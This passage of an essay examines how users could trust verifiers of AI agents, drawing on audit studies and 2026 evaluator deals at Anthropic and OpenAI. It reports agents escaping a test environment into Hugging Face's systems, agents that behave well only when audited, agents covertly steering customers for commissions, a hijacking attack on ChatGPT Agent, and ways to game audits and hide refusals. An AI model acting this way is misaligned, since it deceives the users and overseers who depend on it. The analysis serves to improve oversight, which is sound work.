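Towards the end, the colleges also visited a sample of plants audited under the old system. Auditors had reported that 93% of these plants met the limit for dust from their boilers, but the colleges found that 59% exceeded it. Almost three-quarters of the auditors' readings lay between 75% and 100% of the limit, compared with 19% of the colleges'. Auditors who invented readings apparently chose numbers that would pass without looking suspiciously good. They also reported readings in this range for some plants that were much cleaner, probably because inventing a figure cost less than measuring.

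The table covers all the pollutants. The last column is calculated from the study's estimates, assuming that no auditor failed a reading that was really within the limit. If some did, the share of false passes was higher.

| System | Within the limit according to auditors | Within the limit according to the colleges | Share of passes that were false |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plant chooses and pays the auditor | 85% | 56% | At least 34% |
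| Random auditor, central pool, re-checks | 67% | 62% | At least 8% |

Under the old system, a regulator who knew nothing about a reading would have put the chance of a violation at 44%, and a pass would have lowered that estimate to 34% at best. Under the new system, a pass could lower the estimate from 38% to about 8%.

In the second year, 15 of the 34 audit firms worked under both systems at once. The same firm was 18 percentage points less likely to report a reading as within the limit when the pool was paying. The same people with the same training gave different reports under different contracts, so honest firms had not simply replaced dishonest ones. A user who has established that a verifier is competent, or that it was honest for somebody else, still needs to know who is paying it now.

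The factories' average pollution also fell, by about 0.2 standard deviations, almost entirely because the dirtiest plants cleaned up. These were the plants whose electricity the regulator was most likely to cut off. The share of readings within the limit barely changed. Honest reports seem to have improved behaviour where the regulator was ready to act on them.

Duflo and colleagues tested the four changes as a package, so they can't say how much each contributed. Reported pollution jumped when the accuracy bonus began, which suggests the bonus helped, although every auditor in the new system got it at the same time. Re-checks may also have helped by themselves, because auditors who had recently had a client re-checked became more accurate even at plants under the old system. The researchers doubt that higher pay alone would have helped much, since an auditor could have taken the money and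 kept inventing numbers.

The re-checks served the same purpose as the planted tests described earlier. Nobody had to plant any, because pollution varies by itself and an auditor who hasn't measured it can't guess the reading. The chain of verifiers ended with the colleges, which had the same equipment as the auditors and no prospect of auditing these factories, because their certificates were for a different class. That made them a reasonable place to stop, though perhaps not permanently. The researchers warn that the colleges might have begun to collude with the auditors if the scheme had lasted longer.

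For AI agents, the bribes would also be larger. The best-paid auditors in Gujarat earned only about $350 more per audit than the worst-paid, which was probably far less than a factory would lose if the regulator closed it. A supplier with millions of dollars in commissions to protect could offer far more. Still, the researchers tentatively estimated that the Gujarat system cost $1,300 per plant and produced $7,300 in benefits from cleaner air and water.

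### A public body that inspects auditors

The United States chose a different remedy after the energy company Enron collapsed in 2001 with accounts that its auditor, Arthur Andersen, had approved. In 2002, Congress created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), which decides who may audit companies listed on US stock markets, inspects the auditors' work and can fine them. But Congress left a conflict of interest in place, because companies still choose and pay their auditors. Duflo and colleagues note that three former heads of the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the US securities regulator, wanted to make companies change auditors regularly, but the law didn't require it.

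It is hard to test whether the inspections work, because the board has to inspect every firm that audits a US-listed company. Some foreign governments, however, don't let the board inspect auditors on their territory, even those whose clients sell shares in the United States. *Does PCAOB inspection access improve audit quality?* (Lamoreaux, 2016) compares these auditors with foreign auditors whom the board could inspect, partly by how readily they warned that a company might fail or had weak financial controls. The auditors open to inspection did better audits, whether or not their country had its own audit regulator. Governments that turn inspectors away may differ in other respects too, so this is weaker evidence than Gujarat's random assignment.

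In *Does the PCAOB international inspection program improve audit quality*, Fung, Raman and Zhu (2017) studied companies from 55 countries that were not listed in the United States but whose auditors had registered with the board. Audits of these companies also improved after the board first inspected the auditor, beyond any effect of expecting an inspection. The auditors had apparently changed how they worked in general. An AI verifier might not do the same if it could tell which of its cases an inspector would see.

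DeFond and Lennox (2015), in *Do PCAOB Inspections Improve the Quality of Internal Control Audits?*, concluded that inspections improved audits of companies' internal controls by making auditors correct faulty procedures. They explain why inspections might not have had this effect. The PCAOB doesn't choose the audits it inspects at random, so the faults it finds may be unrepresentative. Auditors also have a reason to resist corrections, since stricter work raises their fees and produces more bad news, and both make a client more likely to dismiss them.

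Gipper, Leuz and Maffett (2015), in *Public Audit Oversight and Reporting Credibility*, looked at investors instead. The inspections began to affect different companies at different times, and once they did, a company's share price responded more strongly to surprising profit figures. Investors seem to have put more faith in the accounts, but this doesn't show that the accounts deserved it. The other studies have a related weakness, because an auditor who issues more warnings is probably trying harder but isn't necessarily right more often.

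The SEC appoints the board's members, approves its budget and rules, and since a Supreme Court decision in 2010 can remove members without giving a reason. The president appoints the SEC's commissioners with the Senate's consent, and Congress can change or repeal the law that created the board. The chain of oversight therefore ends with voters, as Hurwicz proposed. But voters choose a president and a Congress on many other grounds, and few of them can judge how well the board inspects auditors, so they would mainly notice failures on the scale of Enron.

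In May 2025 the House of Representatives passed a budget bill that would have abolished the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board and given its work to the SEC. The Senate's parliamentarian ruled that the provision didn't belong in a budget bill, and Congress passed the final version without it. The board's chair, Erica Williams, left that July, reportedly at the request of the SEC's chairman. These events showed how much the board's independence depends on the SEC and Congress.

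A pension lasts longer than most political arrangements. If the user relies on a public office that inspects AI agents, she needs it to keep its powers, budget and staff for thirty years. She can't judge the inspections, but she can see from the news whether the office still carries them out. If the inspections stop, she no longer has her reason for ending the chain of checks at that office and should choose again where to end it.

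### A third rating agency

Credit-rating agencies judge how likely a borrower is to repay its debts. Moody's and Standard & Poor's long dominated the business, and many politicians thought it needed more competition. A third agency, Fitch, then increased its share of corporate bond ratings in a typical industry from less than a tenth in 1997 to about a third in 2007.

*How did increased competition affect credit ratings?* (Becker and Milbourn, 2011) compared the ratings that the two older agencies issued between 1995 and 2006 across industries where Fitch had grown at different rates. Where Fitch gained market share, the older agencies' ratings went up. When Fitch's share rose by about 14 percentage points, roughly one company in five moved up a step, such as from A− to A, or one in nine after allowing for lasting differences between companies. The effect was stronger for companies with more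 debt, which had more to gain from a flattering rating.

Ratings also became worse at predicting default. The table compares the risk of default within three years for companies the agencies considered speculative and companies they considered safe.

| Fitch's market share | How many times as likely speculative companies were to default |
|---|---|
| 13% | 7.7 |
| About average | 4.7 |
| 31% | 2.2 |

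Defaults are rare, and this analysis included only 186, so the exact figures are uncertain. When the researchers used the full rating scale and compared two of its most common grades, the ratio fell less steeply, from 2.4 to 1.5.

Becker and Milbourn favor reputation as the explanation. An agency that rates a client too generously risks its good name, which brings in future business. If a competitor will take part of that business anyway, the good name is worth less, so the agency has less to lose by being generous. They also checked some explanations that don't involve generous ratings. One was that Fitch had grown in industries where defaults are hard to predict, but companies' accounts predicted defaults just as well in those industries as elsewhere.

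Others have disputed the result. *Does Increased Competition Affect Credit Ratings?* (2015) re-examined Fitch's growth, controlling for unobserved differences between industries, and reported no relation between Fitch's market share and the level of ratings. *Does competition improve sovereign credit rating quality* reports that the two older agencies' ratings of government debt were higher after Fitch gained market share but lower after DBRS, a smaller agency, did. Together, these studies suggest that competition did not reliably make ratings more accurate.

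Fitch and Moody's competed for the borrowers who pay for ratings, so Fitch had little to gain by proving that Moody's had been too generous to one of them. In the debates and contests described earlier, however, a verifier earns its reward by exposing a rival's false report. These two kinds of competition can have opposite effects, so a user learns very little from the fact that a market has ten AI verifiers until she knows how they compete. If all ten sell certificates to suppliers, adding more verifiers may make the certificates more lenient.

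Unlike credit rating agencies, share analysts get their income indirectly from the investors who use their recommendations. Becker and Milbourn cite a study by Hong and Kacperczyk in which competition among analysts had good effects. However, analysts make short-term predictions, while a bond may have ten or twenty years to run when an agency first rates it. The good effects may therefore come from the source of the money, the speed of the feedback, or both. A verifier of pension agents that worked for users would have a similar source of income to the analysts, but would not get feedback as quickly.

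Verifiers may also find it hard to keep users paying. Rating agencies originally charged investors but switched to charging borrowers in the early 1970s, around the time cheap photocopying let subscribers easily pass ratings on to others. A report on an AI agent is even easier to copy. If each user waits for somebody else to buy it, a verifier will charge suppliers instead to stay in business. A consumer group or a levy on all users could prevent this, much as the central pool did in Gujarat.

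An AI supplier would also be able to suppress a bad report more easily than a company that issues bonds. Moody's and Standard & Poor's use published accounts to rate practically every US corporate bond, whether or not the company pays, so a company can't suppress a bad rating by refusing to buy it. Agencies can't do this for complicated financial products, because the seller can withhold the information they need. An AI agent resembles those products, since a verifier needs the supplier's permission to look inside it. Suppose that honest verifiers each catch 80% of disloyal agents, independently of one another. A supplier that has a disloyal agent examined by five of them and publishes only the most favourable report will get a pass 67% of the time. The user should therefore ask how many verifiers examined the agent, and requiring suppliers to publish every report would protect her better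 than adding a sixth verifier.

### Who brought large frauds to light

Instead of relying on a few appointed verifiers, the user might hope that someone would notice a disloyal agent and report it. *Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?* (Dyck, Morse and Zingales, 2007) gives some idea of how often this works. It examines all the reported frauds at large US companies between 1996 and 2004 and identifies who revealed each one. The figures come from this working paper, which preceded the article published in 2010.

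| Who revealed the fraud | Share of cases | What they stood to gain or lose |
|---|---|---|
| Employees | 19% | Sometimes a reward, if the fraud was against the government |
| Industry regulators | 16% | It was part of their work |
| Journalists | 14% | Reputation, in large cases |
| Auditors | 14% | They might lose the client |
| The SEC | 6% | It was part of its work |

People whose job was to look for fraud found only about 35% of it before the reforms of 2002 and slightly over half afterwards, which may count in favour of the reforms. Others revealed the rest, and no single group was responsible for more than a fifth. Someone who relied only on the official guardians would therefore have missed much of the fraud.

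Part of the explanation is that employees see things an outsider would have to discover. Money also matters. US law gives people who report frauds against the government a share of the money it recovers, and Dyck and colleagues found that such rewards affected who came forward without producing more frivolous lawsuits. This slightly eases Strulovici's worry that large rewards tempt people to invent accusations, although courts examined these accusations before anyone was paid. Dyck and colleagues also found that hope of a better reputation generally motivated people only weakly, except for journalists working on big stories.

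The study necessarily omits frauds that nobody found. It may also be unfair to auditors, because it gives them no credit for deterring fraud.

An AI supplier has employees too, and one email from a sales manager about commissions could be enough to expose it. How likely this is depends on how many people know. Suppose each person who knows about a commission has a 2% chance of reporting it each year, independently of the others. The chance that at least one of them reports it within a year is then 64% if fifty people know and 10% if five do. If AI systems take over more of the work inside the supplier, fewer people will have anything to report. And if the agent's bias is unintentional, perhaps nobody at the company knows about it.

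### Which kinds of disloyalty would show

In all these cases, someone with less expertise than the auditor could eventually see who had been right. A regulator doesn't need to know how to sample a chimney to see that a reading of 300 is above a limit of 150. Bondholders notice when payments stop. Enron's bankruptcy gave even people with no training in accounting a reason to doubt its accounts. An AI agent's disloyalty may or may not leave comparable evidence that a non-expert could recognize.

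| What the agent does | What would reveal it | How soon |
|---|---|---|
| Sends the user's money to a stranger | Her bank statement | Within weeks |
| Buys a fund when an identical one costs less | A comparison of prices | As soon as anyone looks |
| Earns the supplier a secret commission | A payment record or a talkative employee | Perhaps never, but one document is enough |
| Never asks how she feels about charges | A comparison of many conversations | Only if someone keeps and studies them |
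| Sells her a guarantee that isn't worth its price to her | Nothing in her own account | Perhaps never |
| Never mentions that she could pay off her mortgage instead | Nothing in her own account | Perhaps never |

The guarantee would be difficult to judge even after thirty years. If there was no crash, she paid for protection she didn't use, but it may still have been worth buying, like fire insurance on a house that never burns down. After a crash, she may be grateful for a guarantee that was a bad buy when the agent chose it. A single outcome is weak evidence of the quality of advice. This is also true of ratings, since a safe company sometimes fails. Becker and Milbourn could grade the agencies only because they had about 18,700 yearly ratings to compare with later defaults.

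Pooling many customers' results would help in the same way. Suppose that a supplier's steering costs its customers half a percentage point a year through poorer investments, with no separate charge that anyone could look up. Suppose also that a customer's return typically varies by ten percentage points from year to year. Even if she knew exactly what a loyal agent would earn on average, she would need over 1,500 years of her own results to distinguish the steering from bad luck. A consumer group that compared two agents could do it in a single year with about 3,100 customers of each, if their luck was independent and the two groups were otherwise alike. (In reality their luck would be partly shared, because they all invest in the same markets, and a cautious customer may prefer a different agent from a bold one.)

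A supplier could defeat this comparison by having its agent steer only a few customers. If the agent steered one customer in a hundred, the average would move a hundredth as far, and the group would need about 31 million customers of each agent to detect the steering. The supplier would also have good reason to pick the customers least likely to share their results.

The Gujarat scheme suits only the parts of an AI verifier's work where there is something to measure or look up, such as a fund's charges or the answers of a frozen copy of the agent. In Gujarat, agreement was valuable because both parties had measured the same chimney with an instrument. If the scheme were copied directly, a second AI system would repeat a fifth of the verifier's judgements, and the verifier would be rewarded when the two agreed. But two systems with the same blind spot would also agree, so the verifier could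 be rewarded for a mistake they share.

Gujarat's auditors arranged their visits in advance, so a plant could distort the measurement by running its filters just for the day. An AI agent that recognises an audit can likewise behave well only while it is being audited. The colleges avoided this by arriving unannounced, and an auditor of AI agents would have to make its questions look like those of an ordinary customer.

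None of these methods can show whether the agent should have mentioned the mortgage, because there is no payment to trace and no false statement to check. To find out, the user would need someone to review her finances from scratch, and she would then have to decide whether to trust that person's judgement.

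## How AI evaluators are themselves checked in 2026

Nobody yet inspects the people who evaluate AI, although in the United States a public board inspects the people who audit companies. During 2026 several organisations began to examine AI developers from the inside, and they are the first realistic candidates to anchor the user's chain of verifiers. But most of them depend on the developer for access, at least one depends on it for money, and the developer often has a say in what they publish.

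### What each level of audit takes for granted

*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) sorts audits of the leading AI developers into four levels by how much the auditor must still take on trust.

At level 1, an auditor spends a few weeks or months testing a model from outside and largely believes what the company says about everything else. At level 2, the auditor gathers its own evidence, for example by repeating some of the company's internal tests and confirming that customers get the same model it examined. Level 3 auditors stay for years and may look at any system or decision. Level 4 uses tamper-evident records, unannounced inspections and rewards for whistleblowers, which are meant to catch a company that is trying hard to cheat.

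| Level | What the auditor still assumes | What it can miss | Rough cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | The company's statements are true | Any deliberate concealment | $300,000 to $600,000 |
| 2 | The areas it sampled are typical, and the company isn't actively deceiving it | Hidden training runs, sophisticated fraud | $1 million or more |
| 3 | The monitoring works, and at least one auditor is honest and competent | Tampered monitoring, collusion among several parties | Several million dollars a year |
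| 4 | Nobody has invented a completely new way to evade the checks | Exactly that, or an unknown flaw in well-studied cryptography | Several million dollars a year |

In January 2026 only level 1 was achievable straight away. Brundage and colleagues thought level 2 possible by the middle of the year with some investment. They called level 3 at least very difficult and level 4 infeasible at the time of writing, although they thought it might become possible in late 2027 if large investments began soon. (The costs are loose estimates too.)

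The customer who rents computing power also relies on at least one company being honest, but she can settle any dispute by checking a single step. Two auditors couldn't settle a dispute that way if they disagreed about whether a company's safety team has enough influence over its release decisions. Brundage and colleagues therefore add an oversight body at level 3, which reads the unredacted reports and can inspect the audit. They also want policymakers to set up an "auditor of auditors" modelled on the accounting oversight board. It could withdraw an auditor's accreditation, and a government would approve its standards, so the chain of checks would end with a government, as it does for accountants.

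Level 4 relies less on any one auditor by requiring several independently selected teams to verify the company without any shared dependencies. This is hard to achieve in AI audits. Two teams that use the same AI model to read the company's records share a dependency, and the experiments with AI judges suggest that even different models would often overlook the same things.

Level 3 requires someone other than the supplier to collect the money and hire the auditor. For a supplier with many users, finding someone to do this is probably harder than paying for the audit. An audit at $5 million a year would cost a supplier with a million users $5 per user a year.

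Several of the paper's authors work for organisations that carry out such assessments, including METR, Apollo Research and Transluce. They know the practical difficulties well, and their organisations would benefit from more demand for audits.

### An evaluator with other business at stake

In July 2026, a group of OpenAI's agents got out of a test environment during a cybersecurity exercise and entered the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. On 12 September, Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, pledged to have independent evaluators work inside his company. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, also promised outsiders "employee-like access".

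Six days later Anthropic named its first evaluator, the consulting company Accenture. According to Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026), embedded evaluators will have access comparable to an employee's. They will be able to watch models during training, follow decisions about those models and speak directly to staff. This is more access than most outside evaluators have had. Each company expects to invest at least $1 billion in such work over five years.

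Accenture also sells Anthropic's products. NDTV Profit's *Anthropic To Embed Accenture Evaluators To Test AI Safety* describes a 2025 partnership under which Accenture formed a group of 30,000 people to be trained on Anthropic's model Claude, and a security product from March 2026 that runs on Claude. Accenture had projected that its work with key AI partners, including Anthropic, would more than double in the coming year. If Accenture's evaluators found something that made businesses wary of Claude, its consultants would lose sales.

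On the day of the announcement, more than 100 AI researchers, including Geoffrey Hinton, published a letter about evaluators of this kind. The Straits Times' *Anthropic picks Accenture for in-house AI safety evaluation* lists the researchers' minimum conditions: AI companies should not own or govern an evaluator or have other significant business with it, and nobody should reward it based on its findings. Accenture seems to fail the condition on other business.

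The condition on rewards is weaker than it looks because it allows an evaluator to take a flat fee from a company that can hire someone else next time, as the factories in Gujarat could.

Anthropic says it will fund Accenture's work directly because the work is urgent, but that long-term funding should come from pooled or government sources. It also concedes that no standards yet exist for what embedded evaluators should see or how they should report. According to ITPro's *Anthropic moves fast on AI safety concerns with Accenture “embedded evaluator” partnership*, the arrangement is not exclusive, and Anthropic promised to name further evaluators within weeks. One could defend the choice of Accenture by arguing that few organisations could supply enough staff quickly and that it knows how businesses use AI. That would be a reason to think it competent, but the user would still need a reason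 to think Accenture would report a finding that hurt its own sales.

METR, a Californian non-profit, would avoid the problem of payment. Anthropic was in talks to have METR take part using METR's own funds, and METR says it accepts no money from AI companies or their executives. But David Sacks, a former White House adviser on AI, and others question its independence because of its ties to Anthropic's investors and staff, The Straits Times reports. Such ties are harder to judge than a contract, because they might bias METR or might just reflect a small field in which most experts know one another.

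### The terms OpenAI agreed with its assessors

OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, dated 16 November, announced agreements with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. The four have different tasks and terms.

Apollo Research has the broadest task. Its *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team of six that will work inside OpenAI for four months to study whether models try to subvert the mechanisms meant to keep them aligned and under control. The team will look for signs of such attempts in training, in tests and in OpenAI's own use of the models, and will ask whether anyone could detect the reasoning behind them.

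Transluce will examine OpenAI's tests for problems such as deception and manipulation, so it is partly checking an evaluator. According to Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*, its staff will have access to a handful of models and a selection of the tests for six weeks, starting in early December. OpenAI pays Transluce only for computing, devices and workspace, but it must approve the people Transluce sends. Transluce writes that this arrangement is not comparable to "employee-level" access.

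METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, a stage of training in which a model learns from rewards. It can set its own priorities within that run. However, Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) points to a footnote in which OpenAI acknowledges that the scope is narrower than METR had proposed. (The magazine's parent company is suing OpenAI.)

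Goodfire will study what happens inside models during training. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* notes that the "primary audience" for Goodfire's findings is OpenAI's own researchers, although Goodfire will also publish. Its role sounds closer to that of a contractor improving a product than that of a verifier reporting to the public.

OpenAI can ask for redactions of confidential information before Apollo or Transluce publishes. It may not ask Apollo to redact a finding simply because it is unfavourable, but it can remove the evidence behind a conclusion. Infobae's *OpenAI incorporará investigadores externos* (2026) points out that this could make it hard for others to check how Apollo reached that conclusion. Users would then have to trust the auditor. Transluce may not publish any results about models that OpenAI uses only internally.

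*OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI's principles for outside assessors also include a period for fixing problems before the findings are published. This delay makes good sense for a security hole that attackers could use, but less for an agent that steers people towards expensive funds, because users would keep buying those funds until the report came out.

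Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) gives both sides of the argument about assessors' access to OpenAI. Sydney Von Arx, the founder of the safety research group Nightingale, objects that none of the four assessors can read OpenAI's internal Slack and that only two seem able to interview employees. Lama Ahmad of OpenAI replies that the assessors get deep access to some of the company's most sensitive tools and models. OpenAI adds that embedded evaluation has no established standards and that the company expects to deepen these relationships. But OpenAI promised more than this in September, and it hasn't shown that the narrower terms are enough for the questions it has set.

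### What a reader can learn from a refusal

Transluce will publish what access it asked for, what OpenAI declined, and how this affected its conclusions. Apollo has a similar right to explain the limits of its work. These rights may be more useful to an outsider than some extra access for the evaluators, because they let the outsider see what the company withheld.

The seller's refusal to state the grade of his guarantee was evidence against him because he had no innocent reason to stay silent. OpenAI does have innocent reasons to withhold information, such as protecting trade secrets. Suppose an assessor makes 100 requests, 10 of which would reveal a fault, and the company refuses 9 of those 10. If it also refuses 27 of the 90 harmless requests, 25% of the refused requests would have revealed a fault. If it refuses only 3 of the harmless ones, the share is 75%. A company with something to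 hide can therefore make its refusals less suspicious by refusing many harmless requests too.

An assessor can limit this by describing each refused request in enough detail for other experts to judge whether the reason given is plausible. It can also appeal, as Transluce can, to OpenAI's executives and then to the Safety and Security Committee, which will receive Transluce's full, unredacted findings. The committee belongs to the board of the OpenAI Foundation, the non-profit that controls the company. According to *OpenAI Report Card* (2026), a critical review of OpenAI's governance, only two of the foundation's 11 directors do not also sit on the company's board. Appeals therefore end with a group drawn largely from the people who run OpenAI, though the committee may well be more independent than the board as a whole.

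A company can offer an assessor the chance to do further assessments, as well as money. Transluce and OpenAI intend to follow the pilot with a broader assessment in early 2027, but they haven't settled the details. A harsh first report might make that second assessment less likely, even though Transluce isn't being paid for its findings in the first. Transluce has some protection because people would notice if OpenAI cancelled the second assessment after a harsh report.

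EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (2026) reported on 4 December that, according to Apollo, OpenAI had narrowed Apollo's pilot, and that this might leave Apollo unable to reach a conclusion about OpenAI's models or safeguards. If this is right, it is a reason to criticise OpenAI's terms and to value Apollo's right to talk about them.

### The dismissals at OpenAI

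Before the November announcement, OpenAI dismissed three safety employees. One of them, Tomek Korbak, had been the technical contact for two outside evaluators who investigated the Hugging Face attack. The three have since said they fear OpenAI is abandoning its promise on embedded evaluators, and Korbak called it an overpromise the company wants to "quietly walk back".

The reason for the dismissals is disputed. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz writes in his newsletter, thezvi, that the three were ostensibly dismissed for sharing information inappropriately while working with outsiders on safety. He leaves open whether the dismissals were justified. A company is entitled to punish real leaks, but public statements don't show whether these leaks were real.

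Whatever the reason, other employees may conclude that talking to evaluators is risky. That would be a serious loss, since employees revealed more of the large American frauds discussed above than any other group. Apollo's terms already restrict these conversations. If an employee whom OpenAI hasn't approved contacts Apollo's assessors, the assessors must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation. Even after an approved conversation, Apollo may publish what it learned only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it in some other way.

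OpenAI says that assessors may ask to speak to more employees and that it has a process for confirming what they learn informally. This would work for an assessor who already knew whom to ask, but it offers little to an engineer who has noticed a problem and would rather OpenAI did not know who reported it.

### Evaluators who need AI to read the evidence

More access doesn't help an evaluator who can't get through the material. Two METR staff members and a researcher from another non-profit investigated the Hugging Face attack at OpenAI. Mother Jones reports that they spent six days on site over three visits. They had so much material that they "had to heavily delegate" the analysis to AI agents, whose judgement and reliability they described as much worse than those of human researchers. Ryan Greenblatt, one of the three, later wrote that the agents' analyses often lacked key details or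 were wrong, overconfident or hard to understand.

There was therefore one more verifier to trust, which most readers of the investigation's conclusions would not have noticed. Even those who trusted Greenblatt and his colleagues completely were also relying on AI systems that the three themselves considered unreliable. It helped that the investigators said so. They could tell that some of the analyses were bad, so they were still capable enough to judge them. If the AI tools were better at this work than the evaluator using them, the evaluator could no longer judge their analyses and would be in the same position as the pension customer.

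Human analysts with plenty of time would still face gaps in the science of evaluation. In NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026), Alex Mallen of the non-profit Redwood Research says it is very difficult to get results that apply much beyond the specific test settings. Anka Reuel, who studies AI evaluation at Stanford, says people haven't worked out how to evaluate even the simplest form of AI well, and that evaluations get less accurate as systems become more complex. An oversight body could make evaluators honest without solving these scientific problems.

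### Governments as anchors

The UK AI Security Institute and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation are public bodies that test AI models. Because taxpayers fund them, they don't need a developer to renew a contract. Elected governments control them, which gives voters at least some distant influence.

Their record includes useful findings. OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) reports that the American centre found two flaws in ChatGPT Agent, a product that acts on a user's behalf. In some circumstances, a skilled attacker could have used them to take control of the computer systems the agent could reach during a session and impersonate the user on websites she had logged into. The centre at first thought that nobody could exploit the flaws, but it then combined them with a trick that hijacks the agent itself, and this attack worked about half the time.

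TMCnet's *OpenAI Deepens Security Partnerships with US CAISI and UK AISI* adds that OpenAI fixed both flaws within one business day. OpenAI also gave the British institute versions of models with some of the protections removed. The institute looked for ways around the safeguards against biological weapons and produced more than a dozen reports of weaknesses.

These findings matter to a pension customer whose agent is logged into her accounts, but they protect her only from theft by outsiders, not from commissions. The published examples also come from OpenAI, which had good reason to choose cases that ended well.

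Both institutes did this work under voluntary agreements. In 2023, leading developers pledged to share models with the British institute. *The US Government's AI Safety Gambit* (Haven, 2024) reports that by June 2024 Anthropic and Google DeepMind had done so, but it was uncertain whether OpenAI had given access to any model before its release. Haven also doubts that a government can easily hire the necessary experts, since some AI researchers in the private sector earn nearly $1 million a year. A public body that can't demand access must stay on good terms with the companies it tests, much as a private evaluator must.

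At the end of September 2026, executives of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, SpaceXAI and Nvidia signed a voluntary pledge at the White House to work with "an independent external auditor or evaluator". OpenAI cites the pledge as one reason for its November agreements.

Courts can order a company to hand over documents, which no embedded assessor can do, and they can test each side's claims against the other's evidence. California sued OpenAI in November, and the state's attorney general, Rob Bonta, alleges that the Hugging Face attack was one of 80 incidents that showed a "loss of control". Lawsuits are slow, however, and usually begin only after something has gone visibly wrong.

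| Evaluator | Who pays | Who can check its work | What it must take on trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accenture at Anthropic | Anthropic, for now | Nobody yet, under any agreed standard | That an employee's view of the company is complete |
| Transluce at OpenAI | Transluce, apart from computing and facilities | OpenAI's committee in full, readers in part | That the tests OpenAI selects are typical |
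| METR at OpenAI | METR says it takes no money from AI companies | Readers, as far as they can see the evidence | That the records it receives are complete |
| Government institutes | Taxpayers | Elected governments | That the company will release the model it shared |

### A few evaluators for the whole industry

The same evaluators keep appearing at different AI developers. In Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Survey Responses 02* (2025), OpenAI listed METR and Apollo Research among its outside testers. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) covers several companies. Each gave METR access to its most capable internal models and then approved which non-public information the report could include. Accenture plans to work for developers besides Anthropic.

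An evaluator with many clients depends less on any one of them, just as Diamond's bank, with its many loans, depends less on any one borrower. Such an evaluator can also compare companies. METR's report describes how several developers monitor their own AI systems, which an evaluator with only one client could not have done.

If one evaluator serves the whole industry, its blind spots will affect every developer, and a flaw in its security would expose them all. Satya Nadella, the head of Microsoft, raised a similar concern when he welcomed embedded evaluators but warned against letting a handful of entities control oversight. Level 4 in Brundage and colleagues' scheme is partly a response to the same danger, but nobody can provide it yet.

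### Loyal to the developer

These arrangements examine developers, mostly for dangers to the public, and none was designed to tell an individual whether her agent is loyal to her.

OpenAI describes Apollo's task as finding out whether models could "covertly work against their developers' intentions". An agent that sells an expensive fund because its developer wants the commission is doing what its developer intends, so it could pass such an assessment. The assessment would still help the user somewhat, because an agent that secretly pursued its own goals would be dangerous to her too.

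Transluce's work comes closer. An agent that hides why it recommends a fund is being deceptive, so better tests for deception and manipulation might catch it. But Transluce will judge the quality of OpenAI's tests, and a good test for deception may not include a case in which the agent says only true things and leaves out the charges. Hidden steering also doesn't fit easily into the risks that Brundage and colleagues want auditors to cover: misuse by others, unintended behaviour, poor information security, and social harms such as addiction to AI. If the supplier arranged a commission on purpose, the steering is intended, and nobody outside the company has misused anything.

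The user's supplier may also be a different company from the developer of the underlying model. A pension company could rent a model that had passed every assessment and add an instruction to favour its own funds. The AI sellers in the e-book experiment steered readers because the researchers had instructed them to. An evaluator embedded at the developer would not notice instructions that the supplier added.

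An audit could in principle cover loyalty if a supplier made a definite claim about it, for example that its agent receives no information about commissions and was not trained on sales targets. An auditor with level 2 access could check such a claim against samples of training logs and the agent's instructions. It would still have to assume that the samples were typical and that the supplier wasn't actively deceiving it. If the supplier hides commissions from its users, the auditor has good reason to doubt the second assumption.
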